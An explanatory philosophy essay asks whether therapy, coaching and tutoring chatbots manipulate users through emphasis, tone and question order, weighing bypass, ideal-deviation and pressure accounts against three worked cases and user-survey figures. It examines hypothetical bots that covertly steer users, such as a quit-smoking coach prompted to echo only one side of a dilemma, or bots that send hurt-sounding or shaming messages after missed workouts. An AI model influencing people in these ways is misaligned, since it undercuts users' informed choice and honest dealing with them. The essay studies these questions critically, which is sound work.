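# Benevolent nonrational influence by therapeutic and coaching AI systems

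## What these systems do, and what makes an influence nonrational

Therapeutic chatbots, health coaches and AI tutors are programs that talk with a person, by text or voice, to help them feel better, change a habit or learn something. Some of this help consists of information and argument, but much of it does not. For example, a program may ask about only one side of a dilemma, put a painful thought in different words, or order its questions so that they lead to a particular answer. Human counsellors and teachers have always done these things. Philosophers disagree over whether this counts as manipulation when the person being influenced wants the result.

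### The programs

A therapeutic chatbot uses automated dialogue to give psychological support, explain mental health problems, track symptoms or guide someone through self-help exercises. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this definition for chatbots built for the purpose, as opposed to general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. The replies usually follow an established therapy. Two common models named in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues) are cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the thoughts and habits that keep distress going, and acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to act on what they value even while having painful thoughts.

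A coaching chatbot uses conversation to help someone change a particular behaviour, called the target behaviour, for example by smoking less or sleeping more. An AI tutor is meant to build knowledge or skill, and its designers often want it to withhold the answer and ask the pupil for the next step. A single general-purpose chatbot can do all of this.

Early therapeutic chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa ran mainly on decision trees, using rules to choose among lines that people had written in advance. Newer ones run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and produce new text by predicting what comes next. Such a model gets its conversational manner in two ways. The first is training. After the model has learned from general text, developers train it further on example conversations or on people's ratings of its replies, which makes some ways of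 answering more likely than others. Developers at Dartmouth College trained their chatbot, Therabot, on cognitive behavioural techniques.

The other way is a written instruction, the prompt, which the developer places before the user's first message and the user normally never sees. A prompt for a quit-smoking coach might tell the model to ask open questions, repeat back whatever the user says in favour of stopping, and avoid lecturing. The model then produces replies that fit the instruction, though nobody has written or checked the individual sentences. A prompt alone can be effective. *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which researchers told a language model to act as a therapist, and people generally rated the results as more empathetic and helpful than human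 practitioners.

### How many people use them

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half of adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. One adult in ten turns to a chatbot for emotional support. The survey's closest measure of coaching is use for diet and fitness information, at 20% (chart, Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*).

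Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help because they felt stressed, nervous, sad or angry. A year earlier the share was 13.1%. The newer figure is about the same as the share who had counselling from a professional. Of those users, 63% had told nobody. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) gives a much lower figure for England, where only 2.7% of 24,132 students reported using a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The English survey is some months older, but that cannot explain the gap, since the American figure was already 13.1% a year earlier. The wording of the questions probably explains more of it, because many teenagers who have asked a chatbot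 for help when sad or stressed would not describe that as mental health support.

Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found the same problem across 19 records. They report published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users, and their best guess is about 27%. Polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, and the others averaged nearly 36%. Pew's figure of one adult in ten is equivalent to about one chatbot user in five, which is close to the average for the verified polls, so a fifth of users seems a fair working figure for American adults.

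Most of these people use tools that were not designed for therapy. Of the 349 Belgian users whom Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed, 96% of the students and 87% of the general public had used ChatGPT. They still encounter therapeutic techniques in general-purpose tools. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, 37% of the 157 respondents who got support from general-purpose AI used it for coping tools such as cognitive reframing.

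Figures on AI tutoring measure homework use in general. eSchool News (2026), citing another RAND survey, reports that the share of American students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. That share includes students who just look up the answer, so it overstates how many use AI as a tutor that asks them questions.

### Reasons, threats and the ground between

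Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by offering what one takes to be good reasons and true information. A doctor who gives a smoker the lung cancer figures is doing this. Coercion works by force, or by a threat so serious that nobody could reasonably expect the person to resist it.

Nonrational influence affects a person through means such as tone, emphasis, mood or the order of questions, rather than by giving them reasons to weigh. It can still lead to a sensible belief or decision, because "nonrational" describes only how the influence works. Most real conversations mix argument with tone and emphasis, so it is usually useful to ask which part of an exchange influenced the person.

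Much everyday influence is neither persuasion by reasons nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives examples that few people would call manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body can move someone who already knew the facts. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule invites others to imagine how an action would feel from the other side. People dress up for job interviews, although one good suit is poor evidence of what its wearer is like day to day.

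Some nonrational influence is also unavoidable. There is evidence that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. The surgeon has to give one of these figures, or at least give one first. A chatbot is in the same position, since every reply has some tone and some question has to come first.

Even if some influence is unavoidable, choosing a particular influence on purpose is not automatically innocent, even when it is helpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and cannot help bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The bump he chose is not excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, a developer cannot defend a slanted sequence of questions merely by pointing out that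 every sequence has some slant. The defence has to rest on what this slant does or how it does it.

### Two questions, three accounts

Arguments about manipulation go wrong when people confuse the question of which influences are manipulation (identification) with the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (evaluation). The answers constrain each other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong. It would then always be wrong to comfort a friend with a tone of voice. To avoid that conclusion, they must revise either the definition or the claim that manipulation is always wrong.

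Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A milder view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always a reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. On this view, the interrogator acts rightly on balance, but should still have used an honest argument if one would have worked. A still milder view is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong. In some settings, such as a card game that involves misdirection, the presumption does not hold, so there is no wrong to outweigh.

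A therapeutic chatbot that makes people better can still raise a moral question. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms people, manipulating someone for their own benefit could never be even slightly wrong, and most people who think about it find that hard to accept.

There are three main accounts of what makes an influence manipulative. On the bypass account, an influence is manipulative when it goes around the person's reasoning, whatever its result. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that worked as well as is popularly claimed. Some versions also cover any influence that the person does not notice.

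On the ideal-deviation account, often called the trickery account, an influence is manipulative when it moves, or is meant to move, someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention away from the standards they should meet. These standards, called ideals, include truth for beliefs, fit to the situation for emotions, and relevance for attention.

On the pressure account, manipulating people means pushing them towards a choice by attaching a penalty to refusal, though a milder one than coercion would need. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are the standard examples.

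Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King worked out an early version of the pressure account in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In their example, a doctor lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but feels intimidated, wants a good relationship with the doctor, and agrees to take it. This is not coercion, because the patient could have refused, but the patient agreed to avoid the awkwardness of refusing rather than for any reason to take the drug. A coaching bot that sent messages that sounded hurt after every missed workout would influence its user in much the same way.

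Defining manipulation as pressure leaves out some clear cases. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello into ruin by planting suspicions, with hardly any pressure. Most writers who discuss pressure allow for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they claim only that pressure is enough to make an influence manipulative, not that all manipulation involves pressure. A conversation without pressure can therefore still be manipulative.

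Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover everything people call manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that prompted a complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. This is sensible advice for assessing chatbots, since complaints about them are often vague.

### Three cases

A man who has smoked for twenty years half wants to stop, and signs up with a quit-coach bot. He writes that his cough frightens him and that he would like to be able to run with his daughter. He also writes that the cigarette after work is the only quiet ten minutes of his day. The bot asks about the cough and the running, repeats his answers back to him, and hardly touches on the quiet ten minutes. By the end he has talked mostly about stopping, and he feels more resolved. (This is the central move of motivational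 interviewing, a counselling style that strengthens a person's motivation to change by drawing out their own reasons for it.)

A student fails an exam and types "I ruin everything" into a support chatbot. The chatbot suggests she see the exam as one bad result in a subject she finds hard, and as a guide to what to study next. She already knew all of that, but she feels less crushed and opens the textbook.

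A pupil is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20. His AI tutor asks what he could take away from both sides to get rid of the 5. Then it asks what is left, and which number times three makes 15. He types x = 5. The tutor never states the answer or a rule for finding it, but each question leaves him little choice about the next step.

Each of the three users shares the system's goal. The smoker signed up to quit, the student wants to stop feeling worthless and get back to work, and the pupil wants to solve the equation. Nobody tells them anything false, and none of them would be penalized for refusing, so there is nothing to object to on the pressure account.

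The cases differ in how nonrational they are. The smoker's is the clearest example, because the reasons are his own and the bot affects only how much time each one gets. The pupil's is the closest to rational persuasion, because every step is valid algebra and he carries it out himself, though the questions determine which steps he takes.

The cases also differ in whether anyone intended the influence. A language model may not have intentions as a person does, and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires them. Some say it doesn't, while others say that software can manipulate only in a looser sense. Another proposal attributes the manipulation to designers who took too little care over how their system influences people. This disagreement hardly matters for the quit-coach, because a developer deliberately instructed it to draw out reasons for stopping. Intent is harder to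 identify in the student's case if she wrote to a general-purpose chatbot that offers gentler readings of bad news because training made such replies likely.

Suppose, though, that the smoker, the student and the pupil all get what they came for, and that nothing they hear in these conversations is false. Has anyone manipulated them, and if so, was there any reason not to?

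## The view that going around a person's reasoning is manipulation whatever the result

Someone who thinks the quit-coach manipulated the smoker will probably say that it got around his reasoning. In 1974 Lawrence Stern described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing" someone's ability to think rationally or morally in order to bring something about. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, thinks some version of this description is now the most popular account of what makes manipulation distinctive.

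Stern's two verbs, "subvert" and "bypass", mean different things. To subvert someone's reasoning is to make it work badly, so the term requires a standard of good reasoning, which leads towards the ideal-deviation account. To bypass it is just to influence the person by some other route, and on a pure bypass account, only that route determines whether the influence is manipulative. But philosophers have used "bypass" in at least three senses, and a chatbot can bypass reasoning in one sense but not another.

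### Three meanings of "bypass"

On the strictest reading, an influence bypasses reasoning when the person does not deliberate at all. The standard examples are subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning, all imagined as working much better than they do. Eric Cave also counts influence through motives people do not know they have. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, retells Cave's example of a reluctant theatregoer who triggers a companion's unconscious compulsion to check the stove, so that they turn back and miss the play.

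Cave's *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, a 2012 conference draft, defines bypassing another person's rationality as changing their motives by means that rule out a change based on beliefs that, if true, would count in its favour. Cave's main case is a pickup artist who influences a waitress without ever trying to make her believe anything. He asks her questions that bring back past feelings of attraction, ties those feelings to gestures and objects by a sort of hypnosis, and then uses the gestures to attach the feelings to himself.

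This definition is deliberately narrow. Lying to people does not bypass their rationality in Cave's sense, and neither does persuading them to give a consideration more weight than it deserves. The definition therefore doesn't cover the smoker, the student or the pupil. The smoker became more resolved because of things he believes about his cough and his daughter, even if he gave the cough too much weight. Cave also discusses Pat, who has resolved to abstain from sex with Sam for a month, until Sam turns on the charm and desire overwhelms the resolution. Cave finds this troubling but concedes that the definition doesn't cover it, because Sam only strengthened a desire that Pat already had, as the quit-coach did with its user.

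On a looser reading, an influence bypasses reasoning when it is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

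The smoker is a borderline case. He knows that the bot is meant to get him to stop, since he signed up for that. He does not know that it is prompted to repeat back only one side of what he says. He could scroll up and notice that the quiet ten minutes got a single line, but he would first need a reason to look. The pupil can see that his tutor's questions are leading somewhere. The student can read the gentler description of her exam on the screen, and if she is using a general-purpose chatbot, perhaps nobody intended the influence. On this reading, disclosure matters a lot, because the quit-coach's influence would no longer be hidden if it opened by explaining that it would ask mostly about reasons for stopping.

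Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always conceal their real intentions by projecting different ones. On this view, none of the three systems would be manipulative, because a quit-coach meant to get its user to quit does not hide that aim.

On the broadest reading, any nonrational input into a person's deliberation bypasses their reasoning, even though they still deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this reading with Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". All three cases now count to some degree, the smoker's because of emphasis, the student's because of wording, and the pupil's because of the order of the questions. But "perverts" is too strong for this reading, because it suggests that the person ends up deciding worse, and a nonrational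 input may not have that effect.

### The argument written out

The case against the quit-coach has three premises:

1. The bot influences the smoker otherwise than through his reasoning.
2. Any influence that works otherwise than through a person's reasoning is manipulation.
3. Manipulation is always at least pro tanto wrong.

It follows that the bot does something pro tanto wrong.

None of these premises depends on what happens to the smoker afterwards. Suppose he never smokes again, runs with his daughter for years, and is grateful to the developer. Each premise would be just as true or false if he had smoked again the next morning. Manipulation might even improve people's ability to manage their own motives, for example by teaching them to recognise the same trick next time. Cave explicitly argues that a wrongful element would remain, because the manipulator fails to respect that ability,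 whether or not the ability suffers.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that the bot manipulated the smoker, and premise 3 alone adds that this was wrong. Without premise 3, someone could accept that the bot manipulated the smoker and see nothing wrong with it, just as they might admit to having "manipulated" a toddler into putting on a coat.

Even the full conclusion gives the developer only a reason against the method, and the benefit of stopping smoking may well outweigh it. Susser and colleagues similarly think that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative but may still be justified. The conclusion does require the developer to compare the method with alternatives. If an even-handed conversation would have helped the smoker just as much, the developer should have built that instead.

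The argument also works only if "otherwise than through reasoning" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. A reader can easily accept premise 1 on the phrase's broadest reading and premise 2 while thinking of subliminal advertising, but then the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Does the bot go around his reasoning?

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that the smoker did reason. Gorin describes the rational capacities as those that let people revise their beliefs logically, weigh options against their own values, adjust to new information, and act on their judgment of what they have most reason to do. The smoker used these capacities throughout. He thought about his cough and running with his daughter, which both matter by his own values, and came to a judgment. The method depended on this, since questions about a cough would have little effect on a man who did not care about his health.

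Gorin's example is a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. The tactic works only because the voters treat the quotations as a reason to vote for someone like themselves. The candidate plausibly manipulates them, but does so largely through their reasoning.

A defender of premise 1 can reply that the smoker did reason, but that his reasoning does not explain the change in him. Suppose the bot had spent as long on the quiet ten minutes as on the cough. If he would then have ended the conversation less resolved, some of his resolve came from how the bot divided the time, and the time a bot spends on a reason is not evidence of how good the reason is.

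This reply seems right, but it establishes premise 1 only on the broadest reading. Nothing the bot did prevented the smoker from typing that he would miss his ten minutes and wanted to talk about that, so premise 1 is false on Cave's definition. On the hidden-influence reading, whether the premise is true depends on how easily he could have noticed the imbalance.

The same comparison gives a different result for the pupil. If the tutor had first asked him to divide everything by three, which is clumsier but valid, he would still have reached x = 5. The order of the questions affected how he solved the problem, but the algebra determined the answer. Premise 1 is therefore weak in his case, at least for the answer he reached.

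The student's case falls somewhere between them. The exam was one bad result in a hard subject, which is a good reason to doubt "I ruin everything", and being reminded of a reason is a normal way of coming to act on it. Only the part of her relief that came from the gentle wording itself is clearly nonrational.

### Is every such influence manipulation?

Premise 2 is least plausible on the broadest reading. The graphic smoking warnings and the interview suit mentioned earlier count against it. Cohen adds more ordinary examples, such as smiling at a clerk, patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder, or laughing at a friend's joke to show that one is no longer angry.

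Cohen also makes a more general argument from how language works. A listener has to tell from the delivery whether "Go on, do as you said!" is an order, a plea or a sneer, but cannot assess the delivery as a reason. If every influence of this kind were manipulation, all speech would be manipulation.

One way to defend the view is to widen "reasoning" to include fitting emotions. Fear is an apt response to a picture of a diseased lung, so the warning on the packet would engage reason and not count as manipulation. But the defender then has to say which emotional appeals are apt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, that is very close to the question that the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer. Another way is to use "manipulation" as a neutral word for all nonrational influence. Premise 2 then becomes true by definition, and the whole argument depends on premise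 3.

The most promising way to defend premise 2 is to limit it to hidden influence. Neither example then counts against it, because an interviewer knows that candidates dress up and a smoker can see why there is a picture of a lung on the packet. Critics of the hidden-influence view usually point to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are manipulative and hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts to influence someone covertly, but that is hard to believe of a teenager openly nagging for a phone. Still, open manipulation would show only that hidden influence isn't necessary for manipulation, and premise 2 requires only that it be sufficient.

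Much the same is true of the best-known attack on the bypass view. Gorin argues against the claim that manipulation must either bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities by considering several meanings of "subvert" and giving a case of manipulation that doesn't fit each one. One possible meaning is causing a state, such as panic or compulsion, that stops the person thinking properly. Gorin's counterexample is a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to decline a scarce treatment that she has been demanding. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90% do, and she declines. He has caused no panic and has only used a bias that she already had.

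Subverting people's reasoning might, then, mean keeping it from serving their own ends. Gorin's next case counts against this. A man believes that life would be worthless without God. His cousin, who stands to inherit, gives him the strongest available arguments for atheism, and the man thinks them over carefully and kills himself. Given what he believed and valued, his reasoning served his ends. One could answer that reasoning is supposed to find the reasons there actually are, and that he had no good reason to die. So Gorin finally describes someone who plans to tell an enormous lie in two months and prepares by giving the victim only sound advice and good arguments, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. The victim had good reasons for everything they came to believe, including that the plotter was trustworthy, and would still feel manipulated on reading the plotter's diary.

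These cases involve manipulation without a bypass, so they count against defining manipulation as bypassing. They do not count against premise 2, which is about bypasses. They also show that a chatbot can work entirely through good reasons and still be manipulative. For example, a wellness app could give two months of excellent advice to build the trust it needs to sell a worthless supplement.

Manipulation need not have a selfish motive, either. In one of Cohen's examples, Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice, which he intends to follow himself. Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps his voice flat to stop her guessing his plans. He shares her aim and gives her good reasons, but Cohen still judges that he is acting manipulatively. A developer who tells a quit-coach not to sound keen, because keenness makes some smokers more resistant to quitting,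 is doing something quite similar.

Unnoticed kindness is still a problem for premise 2 on the hidden-influence reading. Suppose a support chatbot shortens its sentences and slows its pace when a user is panicking, and the user calms down without noticing why. It seems harsh to call that manipulation. Susser and colleagues could say that it isn't, because they judge a nudge partly by whether it exploits a weakness or tries to correct one. Their example of a harmless nudge is a nutrition label, which encourages people to slow down and think. The chatbot's slower pace arguably helps in a similar way, since a calmer user can think better. But on this answer, the verdict depends on what the influence does to the person's thinking as well as on whether it was hidden.

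The distinction gives a mixed result for the smoker, because the bot made him think harder about his cough but hardly at all about his ten minutes.

### Is manipulation always at least a little wrong?

The best support for premise 3 is Cave's principle of modest motive autonomy, which says that people should not threaten others' capacity to add, drop, reorder, revise or keep their motives on the basis of reflection. The principle is "modest" because it only prohibits imposing motives on people in ways that evade or overwhelm that capacity, and does not require anyone's motives to be especially rational or self-aware. Cave treats it as one moral constraint to be weighed against others, which fits the "pro tanto" in premise 3. Cave also finds versions of it in John Stuart Mill, David Gauthier and Christine Korsgaard, who agree on little else in moral theory.

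Sarah Buss (2005) denies that the value of autonomy explains why manipulation is wrong. She argues that manipulators do not take away their targets' power to choose, and usually rely on it because they need the target to make the choice. She also argues that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since it is "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is falling in love. People who are courting hide their faults, become unusually lively or grave, and act fascinated by each other's stories. If they only argued for their own merits instead, few romances would start.

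Cave replies that the feigned interest in the parrot gives the other person an apparent reason for affection, so it does not bypass anyone's reasoning in Cave's sense or violate the principle. This protects the principle but does not help against the quit-coach, which worked with real reasons. Defenders who use a broader notion of bypassing can reply instead that false beliefs or pressure make a person less able to achieve goals they chose autonomously, and that this is a loss of autonomy even when the power to choose is intact. That is plausible for deceived lovers, but it does not obviously apply to a smoker who has heard nothing false, is under no pressure, and is now closer to a goal he chose.

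*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* relies on a similar link, holding that manipulation disrupts people's authorship of their own lives. *Autonomy and online manipulation* responds that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy is an empirical question. For a quit-coach, one could ask users some weeks later whether they still endorse the decision and can explain it in their own terms. If so, it would be hard to argue that the coach had reduced their autonomy.

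Gorin offers a counterexample to premise 3. A severely depressed patient cannot bring herself to make a choice that she would endorse on reflection, so her doctor frames the figures to get her to make it. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her but that this is not even pro tanto wrong, for two reasons taken together: the depression has left her insufficiently responsive to reasons, and the choice is well supported from her own point of view. A support chatbot talking to someone in the same state might qualify for this exemption. The quit-coach probably would not, because although stopping is well supported from the smoker's point of view, he was thinking clearly enough to list the considerations on both sides, and the bot could have discussed them all with him.

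Cohen goes furthest, claiming in the 2025 book that manipulation is "not even typically bad". Cohen thinks people disagree because they generalize from extreme examples, when most manipulation is more like putting an insecure guest at ease, or getting around an awkwardness that frank discussion would make worse. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen also argues against premise 3. If manipulation were pro tanto wrong as such, every instance would have to contain something that made it wrong. The obvious candidates are deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, and none of them is present in every case.

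How much this damages the argument depends on what counts as manipulation. Cohen treats it as a cluster concept, with no necessary and sufficient conditions. An influence is more clearly manipulative the more it exploits weaknesses, is hidden, has unwanted effects on the person or departs from what people would expect in the situation. Someone who applies the word this widely will naturally find that most manipulation is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the word usually expresses disapproval in ordinary speech, and that a neutral definition doesn't explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

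A defender can drop the word "manipulation" and simply claim that going around someone's reasoning is always pro tanto wrong. On the broadest reading, that claim is very hard to believe, because it implies that there was some moral reason not to pat the colleague on the shoulder. On Cave's narrow reading it is believable, but it doesn't apply to anything the quit-coach did. The hidden-influence version is the one worth taking seriously. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* points out that some well-meant attempts to make another person feel better strike us as objectionable, and that we tend to call them manipulative. A user who later learned that a chatbot had been told to steer the conversation might reasonably feel the same way, however well things turned out.

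Another objection is that such influence is unavoidable, because families, schools and chance all give people motives they never reflected on. A principle against it can therefore seem to fixate on something that happens constantly. Cave uses drowning to make much the same point as the subway example, arguing that deliberately implanting a motive in someone differs morally from their picking one up from their surroundings, just as drowning someone on purpose differs from an accidental drowning. Cave describes deliberate implanting as hijacking another person's efforts to manage their own ends. "Hijacking" fits less easily when the ends are shared, although Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating people to further their own goals still imposes something on them.

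The drowning comparison separates the quit-coach, whose developer chose its slant, from a general-purpose chatbot whose manner became gentle during training without anyone choosing it. But the developer of a support chatbot may choose a calm tone as deliberately as the quit-coach's developer chose to have it dwell on the cough, and users may not notice either one. Most people would object to the slanted questions sooner than to the calm tone, and the bypass account doesn't justify that difference.

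## The view that manipulation means moving someone away from an ideal

On the ideal-deviation account, an influence is manipulative if it moves someone away from an ideal, whether or not it works through reasons. This may be why someone would object to one-sided questions, which can leave a smoker with a lopsided picture of his own choice, but not to a calm tone, which can leave a panicking user about as afraid as the situation warrants.

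### Levers and their proper settings

The best-known version of the account is in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine by its levers. The levers are a person's beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has an ideal setting that people normally try to reach. A manipulative action is an attempt to make someone "fall short of these ideals".

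Beliefs should be relevant as well as true, which amounts to an ideal for attention. A person who dwells on something that hardly matters for the choice at hand falls short of it, even if every thought is accurate. Desires should match what the person believes there is reason to do, so a craving that overrides someone's better judgment also falls short. Noggle thinks emotions serve to make whatever matters most stand out, so fear that makes a trivial danger loom large is misplaced, as is calm that hides a serious one.

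On this view, whether influence is manipulative depends only on whether it moves someone toward or away from an ideal. Barnhill's workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* quotes two of Noggle's examples. In one, someone describes starving children in Rwanda so vividly that a friend becomes sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. In the other, a psychologist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit what the patient already believes there is reason to do. Noggle calls this sort of influence "non-rational counselling" and denies that it is manipulation. On the view that manipulation means bypassing reason, however, the psychologist does manipulate the patient, because conditioning is about as clear a case of bypassing as there is.

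Noggle also compares manipulation to lying. A liar tries to make someone believe something false, and a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something they shouldn't. If the parallel holds, it explains why manipulation is pro tanto wrong even when the manipulator means well, since most people think there is some reason not to tell even a kind lie.

This view doesn't immediately settle whether the quit-coach manipulates the man. If twenty years of habit have kept his attention on the pleasures of smoking, talking about his cough may bring it closer to what matters. But the quiet ten minutes he gets from smoking matter too, because he will need another way to get them. A bot that steers him away from that subject may leave him less ready to decide well.

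### Why calming a groundless fear is not manipulation

Suppose a woman writes to a support chatbot late at night because she is terrified of a fire. She has checked the hob twice and can see from her chair that it is off. The chatbot has no facts to add, so it just answers in short, unhurried, friendly sentences, and after ten minutes the fear has gone. On the ideal-deviation account, the reasoning about her case goes like this:

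1. An emotion should suit the situation.
2. The hob is off and nothing is burning, so hardly any fear would suit her situation.
3. The tone took her from a great deal of fear to hardly any, which is towards the ideal.
4. Nothing else moved away from its ideal. She still believes, correctly, that the hob is off. She wants to go to bed, as she has reason to, and her attention is no longer stuck on the kitchen.
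5. The developer who asked for this tone meant it to reduce excessive fear.
6. An influence is manipulative only if it moves some mental state away from its ideal, or if someone means it to. Neither is true here, so the chatbot did not manipulate her.

On the broadest bypass reading the verdict is the opposite, because the tone gave her nothing to weigh.

The verdict depends on the facts about her kitchen. If gas were leaking, the same sentences in the same tone would move her fear away from where it should be. Step 4 also matters, because a tone can affect how people think as well as calm them. Jason Hanna's example of a paradigm manipulator is someone who uses a certain tone of voice because it will stop the other person thinking for herself. A chatbot so soothing that its users stopped checking hobs would fail at that step, even if tonight's fear was groundless.

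### Barnhill's clause about self-interest

Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account but thinks that it counts too much as manipulation. Noggle's definition covers attempts, but Barnhill thinks that manipulating someone requires success. A father who secretly drugs his daughter to make her agreeable makes her fall short of several ideals, but Barnhill wouldn't call that manipulation, so Barnhill's definition requires the influence to act on the mind more directly than a drug does. Barnhill also excludes lying and intimidation, but admits to having no neat way to do this other than stating the exclusion.

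Barnhill contrasts two uses of the smell of cookies. People who bake cookies before showing their house to buyers are manipulating them, because a temporary smell is a poor reason to want a house. A bakery that puts hot cookies in an open window uses the same technique but isn't manipulating anyone, because the smell is a good reason to want a cookie. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's cheerful manner might be harmless when it gets someone to go for a walk and manipulative when it gets them to buy a subscription.

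The clause about self-interest grew out of some invented stories about George W. Bush. In one, Karl Rove persuades Bush to invade Iraq by telling him that it will help him win re-election. Nobody should start a war for that reason, so Bush has fallen short of an ideal, and Rove knows it. Yet Barnhill thinks that Rove has only given him information and advice, rather than manipulated him. Requiring manipulation to work against the person's interests would exclude this case, but it would also wrongly exclude a nurse who gets a stubborn heart patient to take his medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. She has manipulated him, even though the medicine is good for him.

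Barnhill solves this by asking whether falling short in this way is *typically* bad for the person. Giving in to flirtation typically is, even if it did this patient good, but being too self-interested typically isn't bad for the person. A last clause covers traits that usually serve someone well but will hurt him this time, as when Rove, now secretly working for the other side, goads Bush into acting competitively in a way that will put voters off.

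The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition published in 2014, on which manipulating someone means directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them "in ways typically not in her self-interest" or in ways that are probably not in her self-interest in the present context.

The nurse is the closest of Barnhill's characters to a health coach. A medication app that flirted with its users would be manipulating them under this definition, even if it prevented many heart attacks. So the clause does not exempt influence just because its results are good. It may exempt influence that leads people into errors that typically benefit them, and overconfidence might sometimes be such an error.

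### Noggle's later account

The 1996 definition doesn't easily cover pressure, since a child who nags for a phone doesn't obviously give the parent a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle's later book, *Manipulation* (2025), defines manipulation more widely, as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adopting a faulty belief or emotion is one kind of mistake. Another is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, and Noggle thinks pressure works by producing it. A parent who is sure the phone is a bad idea but buys it to stop the nagging has made a mistake without believing anything false.

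Pressure probably doesn't always work this way. The parent may sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. Giving in would then not be akratic, yet the child still seems to have been manipulative. Someone who exercises only to stop a coaching bot from sending messages that sound hurt could be making an equally sensible trade. The new definition changes nothing in the case of the woman with the hob, because losing a groundless fear is not a mistake of either kind.

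### Whose ideals count

Developers and users may disagree about how much fear, hope or guilt a situation calls for, so it matters whose ideals are the standard for judging manipulation. Noggle considered the correct ideals, the target's and the influencer's, but doubted that there is a correct standard for every emotion, because reasonable people disagree about whether a slight calls for anger or only annoyance. If the target's ideals were the standard, people who didn't know those ideals could never tell whether they were manipulating the target. Noggle therefore chose the ideals that the influencer accepts for the target.

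Claudia Mills had defended a similar view in 1995. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mills says that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", and knows that they are bad. The calming chatbot isn't manipulative on this definition either, because its friendly tone isn't presented as a reason. Barnhill thinks the definition is too narrow because it also excludes sellers who use the smell of cookies to help sell a house, and they manipulate people without presenting the smell as a reason to buy.

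Hanna (2015) holds instead that the mental state must actually be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it. On this account, manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse".

These versions can imply different verdicts about the same chatbot. Suppose a developer sincerely believes that anyone who misses a workout ought to feel deeply ashamed, and has a coaching bot shame users who miss one. On Noggle's version this isn't manipulation, because the users now feel as the developer thinks they should. On Hanna's version it is, assuming that one missed workout doesn't really call for deep shame. Noggle accepts such results, and says that a racist who stirs up racial fears while sincerely thinking them appropriate is not acting manipulatively.

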